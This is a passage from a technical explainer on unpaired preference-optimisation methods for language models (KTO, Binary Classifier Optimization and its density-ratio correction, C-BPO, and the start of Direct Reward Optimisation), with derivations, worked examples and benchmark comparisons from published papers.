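where λ is the weight for that label. The label alone sets the direction: a thumbs-up always raises the response's probability and a thumbs-down always lowers it. These directions are correct for rewards of 1 and 0, because the baseline V(x) then lies between 0 and 1. A poor reference point can only make the updates the wrong size.

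### Estimating the reference point from mismatched pairs

An exact z₀ would require new samples from the policy at every training step, which is slow. KTO instead reuses the responses in the current batch, matched with the wrong prompts. In a batch of four, it pairs prompt 1 with response 2, prompt 2 with response 3, prompt 3 with response 4 and prompt 4 with response 1. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

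ẑ₀ = max( 0, (1/m) · Σ_i log( π(y_j|x_i) / π_ref(y_j|x_i) ) )

Here m is the batch size and y_j is the response from the next record. Every example in the batch uses the same result. Using each prompt's own response instead would save a pass through the model, but people often chose those responses as especially good or bad answers, so their log-ratios tend to be unusually large.

The estimate is biased for several reasons. The KL divergence averages over responses that the policy would write to a prompt, and a mismatched response is rarely one of them. A drop in the probability of a pasta recipe as an answer to an algebra question, for example, is poor evidence of how the policy's algebra has changed. Replacing negative averages with zero raises the estimate. Training can also lower it, because a policy that learns to avoid bad responses may make them less probable after any prompt, including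 a mismatched one.

Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by arguing that people's reference points are also biased, because people overweight the responses they have judged recently. But this does not show that a biased estimate trains a better model. If the model has already undergone supervised fine-tuning on the thumbs-up responses, the estimate soon approaches zero, and they advise setting it to zero to save computation.

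### Easy and hard prompts under one reference point

An exact z₀ for each prompt would remove the baseline V(x). Under the optimal policy, β · ρ(x,y) equals r(x,y) − V(x). Averaging both sides over the policy's own responses gives β · z₀ = E[r] − V(x). Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

β · ( ρ(x,y) − z₀ ) = r(x,y) − E[r]

A response would then count as a gain if it were better than what the policy usually writes for that prompt. This is no longer true when the whole batch shares a single z₀. The table uses the easy and hard prompts from earlier, with β = 0.1 (KTO's usual setting) and a policy that has reached the optimum. The shared reference point is the average of the two prompts' exact reference points.

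| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers under the reference policy | 50% | 5% |
| Good answers under the optimal policy | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Log-ratio of a good answer | 0.69 | 2.99 |
| Exact reference point | 0.69 | 2.99 |
| Good answer relative to the exact reference point | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Good answer relative to the shared reference point, 1.84 | −1.15 | +1.16 |

The policy answers both prompts correctly almost every time, so a good answer should count as neither a gain nor a loss. With the shared reference point, it counts as a loss on the easy prompt and a gain on the hard one.

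In this example, the error barely affects training. When β is 0.1, being 1.15 away from the reference point shrinks an update by only 0.3%, because the logistic curve is almost straight near its centre. But a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so errors can be much larger for long responses. With the same β, an error of 30 would shrink the update by 82%.

A more basic problem appears at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical. Every log-ratio and every exact reference point is then zero, so KTO gives a thumbs-down the same weight on the easy prompt as on the hard one. In the earlier example with β = 1, however, a thumbs-down should have a much larger effect on the easy prompt. Changing λ_D and λ_U does not help, because they are the same for every prompt.

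### Experiments against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues first compared the methods on four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion). They combined three public preference datasets and, for KTO, split the pairs into individually labeled responses. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those that supervised fine-tuning would use as examples, many of them written by people.

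After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Llama models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent further turns of the conversation, while KTO kept responses at about their original length. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it.

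They then took a version of the open model Mistral-7B that had already been fine-tuned on chat data and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table shows scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), and AlpacaEval 2 without length control.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
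| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic curve as in DPO | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

The fourth row is the most relevant to single-trajectory data. Keeping only one response from each pair halved the data and left no two answers to the same prompt to compare, yet KTO still scored 10 points above DPO on GSM8K. However, on TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, KTO scored 31.2, below both DPO (36.5) and the starting model (36.3).

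A further test used OpenAssistant, a dataset whose responses to the same prompt are independent of one another. Keeping only one response per prompt therefore resembles using feedback that never came in pairs, and it cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the output of Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this smaller dataset to the dataset's own responses 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the results show that KTO lost little from the smaller dataset but not that it beat DPO. Human raters saw a clearer difference, preferring the output of KTO on all the data 72.9% of the time and that of DPO 62.1%, over 214 comparisons each.

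To test unbalanced labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded thumbs-up examples before training Llama-7B. With 90% of them gone and λ_D raised to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full dataset. Removing the thumbs-down examples hurt performance more. Trained only on thumbs-up responses, KTO averaged 29.6 or 31.1 across six benchmarks, depending on β, while supervised fine-tuning on the same responses averaged 29.7. Random deletion is also an easier test than real feedback, in which some kinds of prompt attract far more complaints than others.

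### The shape of the curve matters more than z₀

Fixing z₀ at zero lowered KTO's score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard. Replacing 1 − σ with −log σ, the curve in the DPO loss, lowered the scores by 11.0 and 9.4 points. The change of curve therefore accounts for most of KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K. When a straight line replaced the curve, removing the flattening altogether, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed.

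The smaller differences may be noise. Every GSM8K score in the table is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. A score near 50% on such a test has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance could explain the 4.0-point difference but is unlikely to explain the 13.5-point one. Still, one would expect the reference point to have a modest effect, because it can change only the size of updates.

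The table below shows why the curve has so much influence. It lists the relative weight of an update for a thumbs-up response, depending on where the response falls compared with the reference point.

| β · (ρ − z₀) | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO's curve | 0.007 | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.007 |
| DPO's curve | 0.993 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.007 |

Both curves give almost no weight to a good response that the policy has already made much more probable. If the policy has made a supposedly good response much less probable, DPO's curve gives it almost the largest possible weight, while KTO's gives it almost none. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update tends to zero as ρ − z₀ goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded.

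This protects the model from mistakes in the labels. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a response that the policy has learned to avoid, the click has little effect on training. But a correct label on a difficult example can look the same as a mistake, and then it has little effect too. The model can underfit as a result, so Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more passes over the data. A lower β widens the steep part of the curve, which also increases the influence of wrong labels.

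### Contradictory labels

Raters often disagree. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and a share p of raters prefers A, with p above one half. The optimal DPO policy then satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β) · π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)

If the reference policy favours B strongly enough, the trained policy will still produce B more often than A, even though the majority prefers A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update always increases the probability of A relative to B in this situation, if λ_D equals λ_U and z₀ stays fixed during the update. KTO splits each comparison into a thumbs-up for one response and a thumbs-down for the other, so the larger group determines the direction of the update.

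The practical difference is probably small. With β = 0.1 and 60% of raters preferring A, the DPO optimum favours B only if B is more than 58 times as probable as A under the reference policy. With a majority of only 51%, a factor of 1.5 is enough. DPO also makes A more probable relative to B than it was under the reference policy. The KL penalty limits this shift, while the KTO theorem describes only the direction of an update and not where training ends. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that following the majority is not always desirable, since it conflicts with many theories of fairness.

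"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" uses a third result to explain why KTO's responses did better with human judges than with GPT-4 as the judge. If the reference point z₀ stays fixed, adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes the values KTO assigns but not the preferences between responses. The paper infers that preferences alone do not determine how much people value a response. The same theorem also implies a weakness in methods with a fixed reference point, because marking every response to a prompt more harshly will affect training even though it should make no difference to the policy.

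### Contrary results from the SimPO experiments

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) is less favourable to KTO. It introduces a pairwise method, also called SimPO, and compares it with KTO, DPO and several other methods on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, needs no reference policy and requires the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a margin.

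In the "Base" setups, they fine-tuned each base model on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "Instruct" setups, they started from a released chat model, sampled five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K.

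| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| Win rate, KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| Win rate, DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| Win rate, SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| GSM8K, starting model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| GSM8K, KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K, DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
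| GSM8K, SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |

KTO improved on the starting model's win rate in every setup but trailed DPO by 2 to 7 points and SimPO by 8 to 12. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder prompts, it trailed DPO in three of the four setups.

The Mistral Base setup is close to the UltraFeedback experiment of Ethayarajh and colleagues, and KTO beat DPO on GSM8K in both, by 13.5 points in one and about 17 in the other. Their chat results conflict. Without length control, Ethayarajh and colleagues found AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 12.5% for KTO and 7.8% for DPO, whereas Meng and colleagues found 9.1% for KTO and 12.5% for DPO. KTO's advantage in mathematics also depends on the starting model. With Llama 3 Base, KTO and DPO both scored about 7 points below the starting model, and with Llama 3 Instruct, KTO led DPO only because its score fell less.

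The learning rate may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the usual rate for DPO, because the values inside KTO's logistic function tend to be smaller. Meng and colleagues searched only between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, so their KTO models may have learned too slowly. But Ethayarajh and colleagues ran most of their comparisons at DPO's default rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is inside that range, and still found KTO ahead. When they used the higher rate on Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate was 10.6%, below the 14.2% in the SimPO experiments, although other details of the training and scoring may have differed.

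Meng and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser instead of RMSProp and batches of 128 instead of 32. They tuned β and the learning rate for every method, including DPO, which the KTO experiments mostly ran at its default settings. A better-tuned DPO would explain part of the reversal. Careless training of KTO seems a less likely cause, since Meng and colleagues thank one of the KTO paper's authors for advice on training it. The SimPO results favour pairwise training, and they are the stronger evidence for a developer who already has clean pairs and wants a chat model, though they do not help one who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

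### Comparisons from 2026

Newer experiments have not settled which learning rate to use. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO at a rate of 10⁻⁶ because higher rates gave worse results. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both KTO and DPO, a hundredth of the rate recommended for KTO.

Dutulescu and colleagues propose a variant of DPO that reduces the penalty on useful parts of a rejected response. Across 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, it averaged 0.97 points more than DPO and 0.65 more than the best of the other methods. KTO was one of those methods, so its average lead over DPO, if it had one, was at most 0.32 points, far less than its 13.5-point lead on GSM8K in 2024.

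In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested preference tuning on material that differed from the training data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summarising news articles. GPT-5-nano compared the results with reference summaries.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | KTO win rate on news | DPO win rate on news |
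|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 51.1% | 38.3% |
| Reddit and news | 55.4% | 68.5% |

The order of the two methods reversed when the researchers instead used a larger model to create training examples for news. KTO then reached 83.0% and DPO 78.5%, but supervised fine-tuning alone reached 83.4%. The researchers conclude that how a developer adapts a model to new material often matters more than the preference loss.

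### Reasoning, images and diffusion language models

Researchers have adapted KTO to many settings where a good or bad label is easy to obtain. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds labels for the individual steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds feedback on individual functions in a program. *ToolRec* (2026) uses KTO to improve the queries that an on-device assistant suggests to its user. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applies KTO to image generators.

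Most tests of KTO use labels derived from paired comparisons, but *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It tested Qwen3-8B on factual questions with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The reasoned response was labelled good if the model was right only with reasoning, and bad if it was right only without it. This gave 4,830 good responses and 2,143 bad ones, with no pairs. The table shows accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, after training three models on these data.

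| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9% | 28.5% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.9% | 10.9% | 8.5% |

KTO slightly improved the model that had written the responses, slightly worsened a smaller model from the same family, and scored below supervised fine-tuning on the third model. The researchers' own version of KTO, which gives more weight to reasoning steps typical of good or bad responses, scored higher than ordinary KTO on all three models.

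Diffusion language models required a larger change to the loss. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A diffusion model starts from masked text and fills in many positions in parallel over several rounds, which makes it impractical to compute the exact probability of the final response. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each log-probability with a lower bound, estimated by masking random parts of the response and measuring how well the model restores them. The difference between the policy's bound and the reference policy's bound replaces the log-ratio.

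They also drop the mismatched pairs, which would need more of these compute-heavy estimates, and use the average over the correctly matched responses in the batch as the reference point. They prove that, of all reference points shared by every example in the batch, this average minimises the noise from random masking. The proof does not address differences in difficulty between prompts, which both this average and the original estimate ignore.

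The trained version of LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open diffusion model, beat the original 65.9% of the time on a dataset made for KTO and 62.3% of the time on UltraFeedback. A model judged the comparisons, and ties counted as half a win. In experiments with unbalanced data, additional good examples improved the model more than additional bad ones, in line with the weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

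## Binary Classifier Optimization: correcting for which prompts get a thumbs-down

KTO starts from a theory of how people value gains and losses. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar loss from a classifier that predicts whether a response got a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Its method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), also addresses a problem that KTO does not correct for: some kinds of prompt attract far more thumbs-down ratings than others.

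### A classifier made from the policy

A logistic classifier gives each example a score, the logit, and turns it into a probability with σ. A logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means 88%. BCO uses the implicit reward as the logit:

s(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The predicted probability that a person liked the response is then σ(s). No separate network is involved, so the only way to improve the classifier is to change the policy, making liked responses more probable than they were under the reference policy and disliked ones less probable. The usual loss for such a classifier, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label:

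−log σ( s(x,y) )  for a thumbs-up

−log σ( −s(x,y) )  for a thumbs-down

Jung and colleagues prove that this loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss. Take a preferred response with implicit reward s_w and a rejected response to the same prompt with implicit reward s_l, and let a = e^(−s_w) and b = e^(s_l). Because −log σ(z) equals log(1 + e^(−z)), the losses are

log(1 + a)  for the classifier on the preferred response

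log(1 + b)  for the classifier on the rejected response

log(1 + ab)  for DPO on the pair

(1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + ab + a + b, which exceeds 1 + ab because a and b are positive. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the bound. Each classifier term contains only one response, so a developer can average the thumbs-up terms and the thumbs-down terms separately, without needing two responses to the same prompt.

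### What the bound guarantees

If training brings the classifier loss down to 0.3 per pair, the DPO loss on those pairs must be below 0.3. The bound is much less informative early in training. When the policy and the reference policy are still identical, every implicit reward is zero, so the classifier loss is 1.386 and the DPO loss is 0.693. The classifier loss has to halve before the bound alone can show that the DPO loss has improved.

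The bound also does not guarantee that the two losses fall together, or that the same policy minimises both. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses in a pair have implicit rewards of −1 and −3, and an update moves them to 1 and −0.5. The classifier loss falls from 1.36 to 0.79, but the DPO loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20 because the gap between the rewards has narrowed from 2 to 1.5.

### The reward shift

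The difference between the two losses on a pair is

log( 1 + (a + b) / (1 + ab) )

This becomes large when both implicit rewards drift far in the same direction. Jung and colleagues reduce it by subtracting a constant δ, the reward shift, from both rewards. That multiplies a by e^δ and b by e^(−δ). Their product stays the same, so the DPO loss doesn't change and the bound still holds. The sum a + b does change, and is smallest when a = b, which happens at δ = (s_w + s_l)/2, halfway between the two rewards.

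For the pair with rewards of −1 and −3, the midpoint is −2:

| | Classifier, no shift | Classifier, δ = −2 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the preferred response | 1.313 | 0.313 | |
| Loss on the rejected response | 0.049 | 0.313 | |
| Total loss | 1.362 | 0.627 | 0.127 |
| Strength of the push up on the preferred response | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.119 |
| Strength of the push down on the rejected response | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.119 |

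Without the shift, training pushes the preferred response up about fifteen times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. DPO always pushes both equally, and the shift restores that balance. A shift to the midpoint also keeps the difference between the losses below log 2 (0.693), or exactly at log 2 when the two rewards are equal.

Single-response data contain no pairs from which to take a midpoint, so BCO uses one value for every prompt:

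δ = ½ · ( mean of s over thumbs-up responses + mean of s over thumbs-down responses )

A moving average over recent batches keeps δ stable, but all prompts still share the same δ. In the example of the easy and hard prompts with β = 1, the midpoints under the optimal policy are −0.12 and 0.42, and a single δ cannot match both.

Computing δ takes less compute than KTO's reference point because it reuses the log-ratios of responses to their own prompts and needs no mismatched pairs. Unlike KTO's estimate, δ can also be negative. But BCO keeps DPO's logarithmic curve, so it lacks KTO's protection against accidental clicks.

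### When the topic predicts the rating

The proof compares losses on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one liked and one disliked. In chatbot logs, the liked and disliked responses may answer different prompts. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly. Most of its thumbs-up ratings will be on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down ratings on coding prompts. Suppose it gets 1,000 ratings on each kind of prompt, with 80% thumbs-up for writing and 20% for coding.

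| | Writing | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 800 | 200 |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 800 |
| Weight on each thumbs-down, w(x) | 4 | 0.25 |
| Thumbs-down after weighting | 800 | 200 |

A classifier that looked only at the topic would be right 80% of the time, without having learned anything about what makes a response good. Let p₊ and p₋ be the distributions of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Apart from δ, the score that minimises the cross-entropy, if nothing constrained it, would be

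log( p₊(x,y) / p₋(x,y) ) = log( p₊(x) / p₋(x) ) + log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

The first term on the right depends only on the prompt, and the second measures the quality of the response.

The policy's probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, so the prompt term can't lower the probability of every answer to a coding question. But the logs contain only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so training can lower the probability of all the logged ones and move that probability to unrated answers, which may well be worse.

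Jung and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the loss on each thumbs-down by the density ratio w(x) = p₊(x)/p₋(x). With the reward shift included, the losses become

−log σ( s(x,y) − δ )  for a thumbs-up

−w(x) · log σ( δ − s(x,y) )  for a thumbs-down

In the example, each thumbs-down on writing counts as four, and each one on coding counts as a quarter. The two classes then contain the same mix of topics, so the topic no longer helps to predict the label.

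Estimating w(x) takes a second, much smaller classifier. An embedding model with 137 million parameters converts each prompt into a vector, and a logistic regression uses the vector to estimate the probability q that the prompt came from the thumbs-up data. The weight w(x) is then q/(1 − q). This formula assumes equal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. If the numbers are unequal, w(x) is off by a constant factor, and every thumbs-down counts too much or too little. Jung and colleagues averaged eight regressions, each trained on a different split of the data.

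The ratio q/(1 − q) is also the odds of a thumbs-up on that kind of prompt. If the reference policy wrote the logged responses, these odds give its success rate, which the baseline V(x) depends on when rewards are 0 and 1. A thumbs-down then has more effect where the model usually succeeds and less where it usually fails, which is the direction the optimal policy requires. BCO's weights therefore vary with difficulty, even though its δ is the same for every prompt.

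The correction is valid only if the prompt accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of data. Jung and colleagues assume that, for a given prompt, the good and bad responses behind a thumbs-up record follow the same distribution as those behind a thumbs-down record. This assumption would fail if, say, most of the thumbs-down records came from an older version of the model that made different mistakes. The prompts in the two sets must also overlap to some extent, because weighting can't make up for missing examples if nobody ever gives a writing response a thumbs-down.

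Even when these conditions hold, the correction has drawbacks. It weights the thumbs-down prompts to match the thumbs-up ones, so coding, where the model most needs to improve, gets only a fifth of the total weight. Large weights also add noise. An average over the 1,000 weighted thumbs-down records would be about as noisy as one over 308 unweighted records.

Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, a manual page for TRL, describes the correction as an option for data whose liked and disliked prompts differ a lot. By default, TRL trains the small classifier on 1,024 prompts and keeps w(x) between 0.5 and 10. In the example, that lower limit would raise the coding weight from 0.25 to 0.5. The topic alone would then predict the label 55% of the time, still a large improvement on 80%. TRL lists the whole trainer as experimental.

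### Tests of the shift and the weights

The 2024 preprint first tested the reward shift on paired data, where both classes have the same prompts by construction. The researchers trained StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4 as the judge. The plain classifier loss did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it in all four combinations of model and dataset, and it beat DPO in two of them. On Anthropic-HH, KTO's gain over supervised fine-tuning was only about half of DPO's. All the methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, which may have hurt its results.

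To test the density ratio, Jung and colleagues created an artificial mismatch by taking most liked responses from UltraFeedback prompts that people had shared from ChatGPT, and most disliked responses from UltraFeedback prompts in FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks. They then varied the share of the data whose prompts had both a liked and a disliked response. When this share was 25%, KTO and BCO without the weights both fell below the supervised starting model on the FLAN prompts, while BCO with the weights stayed above it. But on the ChatGPT prompts, the weights helped most when the share was high and there was less mismatch to correct. The theory does not predict this, so some of the gain may have another cause.

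A more realistic simulation used UltraFeedback responses from one model at a time and counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, conversational prompts had fairly balanced labels, while FLAN and question-answering prompts had far fewer thumbs-up. The weights improved BCO with both base models and with responses from all three chatbots tested. KTO did not improve StableLM in two of three runs. The table gives StableLM's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses.

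| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classifier only | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With density-ratio weights | 14.8% |
| With both, one regression | 14.6% |
| With both, eight regressions | 16.2% |

With a single regression, the full method did no better than the weights alone, so its advantage depends on a good estimate of the ratio. A variant that gave more weight to prompts with mixed feedback beat both KTO and unweighted BCO. Another variant reversed the correction, matching the thumbs-up prompts to the thumbs-down ones. It performed best against Llama-2-7B-chat but did worse than unweighted BCO against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

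The version that Jung and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the bound and the reward shift but drops the density-ratio correction. Its experiments cover four base models and three datasets. On paired data, BCO performed about as well as DPO. The published version also replaces the simulated thumbs with HelpSteer2's five-point ratings of responses to real users' queries, and BCO improved the models there too. These ratings are closer to real feedback than split pairs are, but they come from annotators who scored what they were given, whereas users choose what to rate, and that choice is a large part of the mismatch problem. The evidence for the density-ratio weights therefore still comes from the preprint's simulations.

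*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) reports results less favourable to BCO. Higuchi and Suzuki removed the pairing from UltraFeedback and trained four models with several single-response methods, and BCO scored below KTO on AlpacaEval with all four. Their own method estimates how much more common a response is among disliked responses than among liked ones, and uses this to move the policy toward the distribution of liked responses. They prove that it converges to that distribution as data accumulate, whatever model of human preference is true. However, the proof assumes that the share of thumbs-up ratings is the same for every prompt, which does not hold in the writing and coding example.

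### BCO as an addition to DPO

Some developers also use BCO on paired data. A BCO term raises the probability of the preferred response until its implicit reward is well above δ, which counters DPO's tendency to let the probabilities of both responses fall. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) adds the DPO and BCO losses to a supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, and calls the combination Mixed Preference Optimization. It gave better overall results than combining the supervised loss with only DPO or only BCO. *CoRe* (2026) uses the same combination to train a model that rewrites search queries for a large video service, and includes BCO to counter the fall in both probabilities.

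### Personalisation and false negatives

The density ratio corrects for prompts that are unevenly spread between the two classes, but it assumes the labels are right. In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapt BCO to a setting where many negative labels are wrong. They want a model that writes like a particular person. That person's past texts serve as thumbs-up examples and other people's texts as thumbs-down examples, so nobody has to rate anything.

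Most of what other people write is perfectly good, however. A headline by another journalist is grammatical, has a sensible length and fits its article, and the target user's headlines share those qualities. Treating it as a bad example teaches the model to avoid them. The proposed method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known positives and the rest could be either. Suppose a share α of the other users' texts are in effect positives. Let L_other be the average loss from labelling other users' texts as negative, and L_own the average loss from labelling the target user's texts as negative. Then

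L_other = α · L_own + (1 − α) · L_neg

where L_neg is the loss on the genuine negatives. Rearranging gives

L_neg = ( L_other − α · L_own ) / (1 − α)

If L_other is 0.9, L_own is 1.5 and α is 0.4, the estimated loss on genuine negatives is 0.5. C-BPO adds this estimate to the ordinary loss on the user's own texts. The subtraction cancels part of the penalty on whatever the user has in common with everyone else. A flexible model could push the estimate below zero by overfitting, so C-BPO replaces negative values with zero. It also keeps a separate moving average of the implicit reward for each class, which makes δ less sensitive to how many examples of each class a batch contains.

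The value of α comes from another small classifier, trained on text embeddings to tell the user's texts from other people's. If it gives the user's held-out texts an average probability of 0.8 of being the user's, and other people's texts an average of 0.2, then α is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The more the user's texts resemble other people's, the larger α is.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with the user's own text. CoPE is a personalised form of DPO whose rejected responses come from the model itself.

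| Task | Supervised fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | CoPE | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.392 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.335 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.539 |

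Ordinary BCO scored below supervised fine-tuning on every task, so adding the uncorrected negatives made the results worse. With the correction, the same kind of data produced the best score on every task, beating CoPE by 0.006 to 0.020. These are modest gains on a measure of shared wording, and no human readers judged whether the texts sounded like the user.

Two more experiments support the explanation about false negatives. When Ma and colleagues chose other users whose texts closely resembled the target user's, KTO and BCO got worse, and C-BPO worked best with a higher α. In a group of similar users, BCO sharply reduced the probability of the other users' texts, while C-BPO largely preserved it.

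The method needs plenty of data from the target user. Target users in the experiments had about 260 to 1,300 past texts on average, depending on the task. When the researchers used less than half of a user's history, including 1.5 texts from other people for each of the user's own gave worse results than including equal numbers. The method also requires other people's raw texts, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy risk. The theory of positive-unlabelled learning fits only loosely, because it assumes that some of the unlabelled examples are real positives, whereas none of the other users' texts came from the target user. Ma and colleagues argue that the overlap lies in shared writing features, which makes α more a tuning parameter than a true proportion.

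Using a single α also assumes that every text from other users is equally likely to be a hidden positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why this is a poor assumption for signals such as copying a response. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation, so an uncopied reply is much more likely to be a hidden positive in the second case. Their reward model estimates two probabilities for each response, that the user liked it and that this user would act on liking it. A copy requires both, so the logs directly determine only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy 20% of some kind of response, they may like all of them but copy one in five, or they may like only 20% and copy all of those. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the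 model distinguishes these cases correctly, but copying data alone is not enough to confirm that it does.

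## Direct Reward Optimisation: learning the baseline alongside the model

KTO and BCO compare every response in a batch with the same number, whether the prompt was easy or hard. Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues introduced at Google DeepMind in 2024, gives each prompt its own baseline by training a second network to predict V(x) alongside the policy. It also accepts any scalar reward, so a rating such as 4 out of 5 doesn't have to be converted to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down first.

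### A regression on the reward

When the policy and the baseline are both optimal, r(x,y) − V(x) equals β times the log-ratio for every response. DRO measures how far a policy and a baseline are from satisfying this identity and squares the difference:

L(π, V) = ½ · E[ ( r(x,y) − V(x) − β · ρ(x,y) )² ]

Here ρ(x,y) is the log-ratio, and the average is over the dataset. The responses can come from any model, and μ(y|x) is their distribution. The expression inside the square is the residual, the part of the reward that V(x) and the log-ratio do not yet explain.

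Each response therefore has a target log-ratio. On the easy prompt from the earlier example, with β = 1, V(x) is 0.620, so the target for a response with a thumbs-up is 0.380. If the log-ratio is only 0.1, the residual is 0.28 and training raises the response's probability. If the log-ratio is already 0.6, the residual is −0.22 and training lowers the probability despite the thumbs-up. KTO would keep raising it, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

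The squared error makes DRO sensitive to wrong labels. When a response that training has made unlikely gets an accidental thumbs-up, KTO barely updates on it, but DRO makes one of the largest updates in the batch, because the residual keeps growing with the distance from the target.

### How the data determine V(x)

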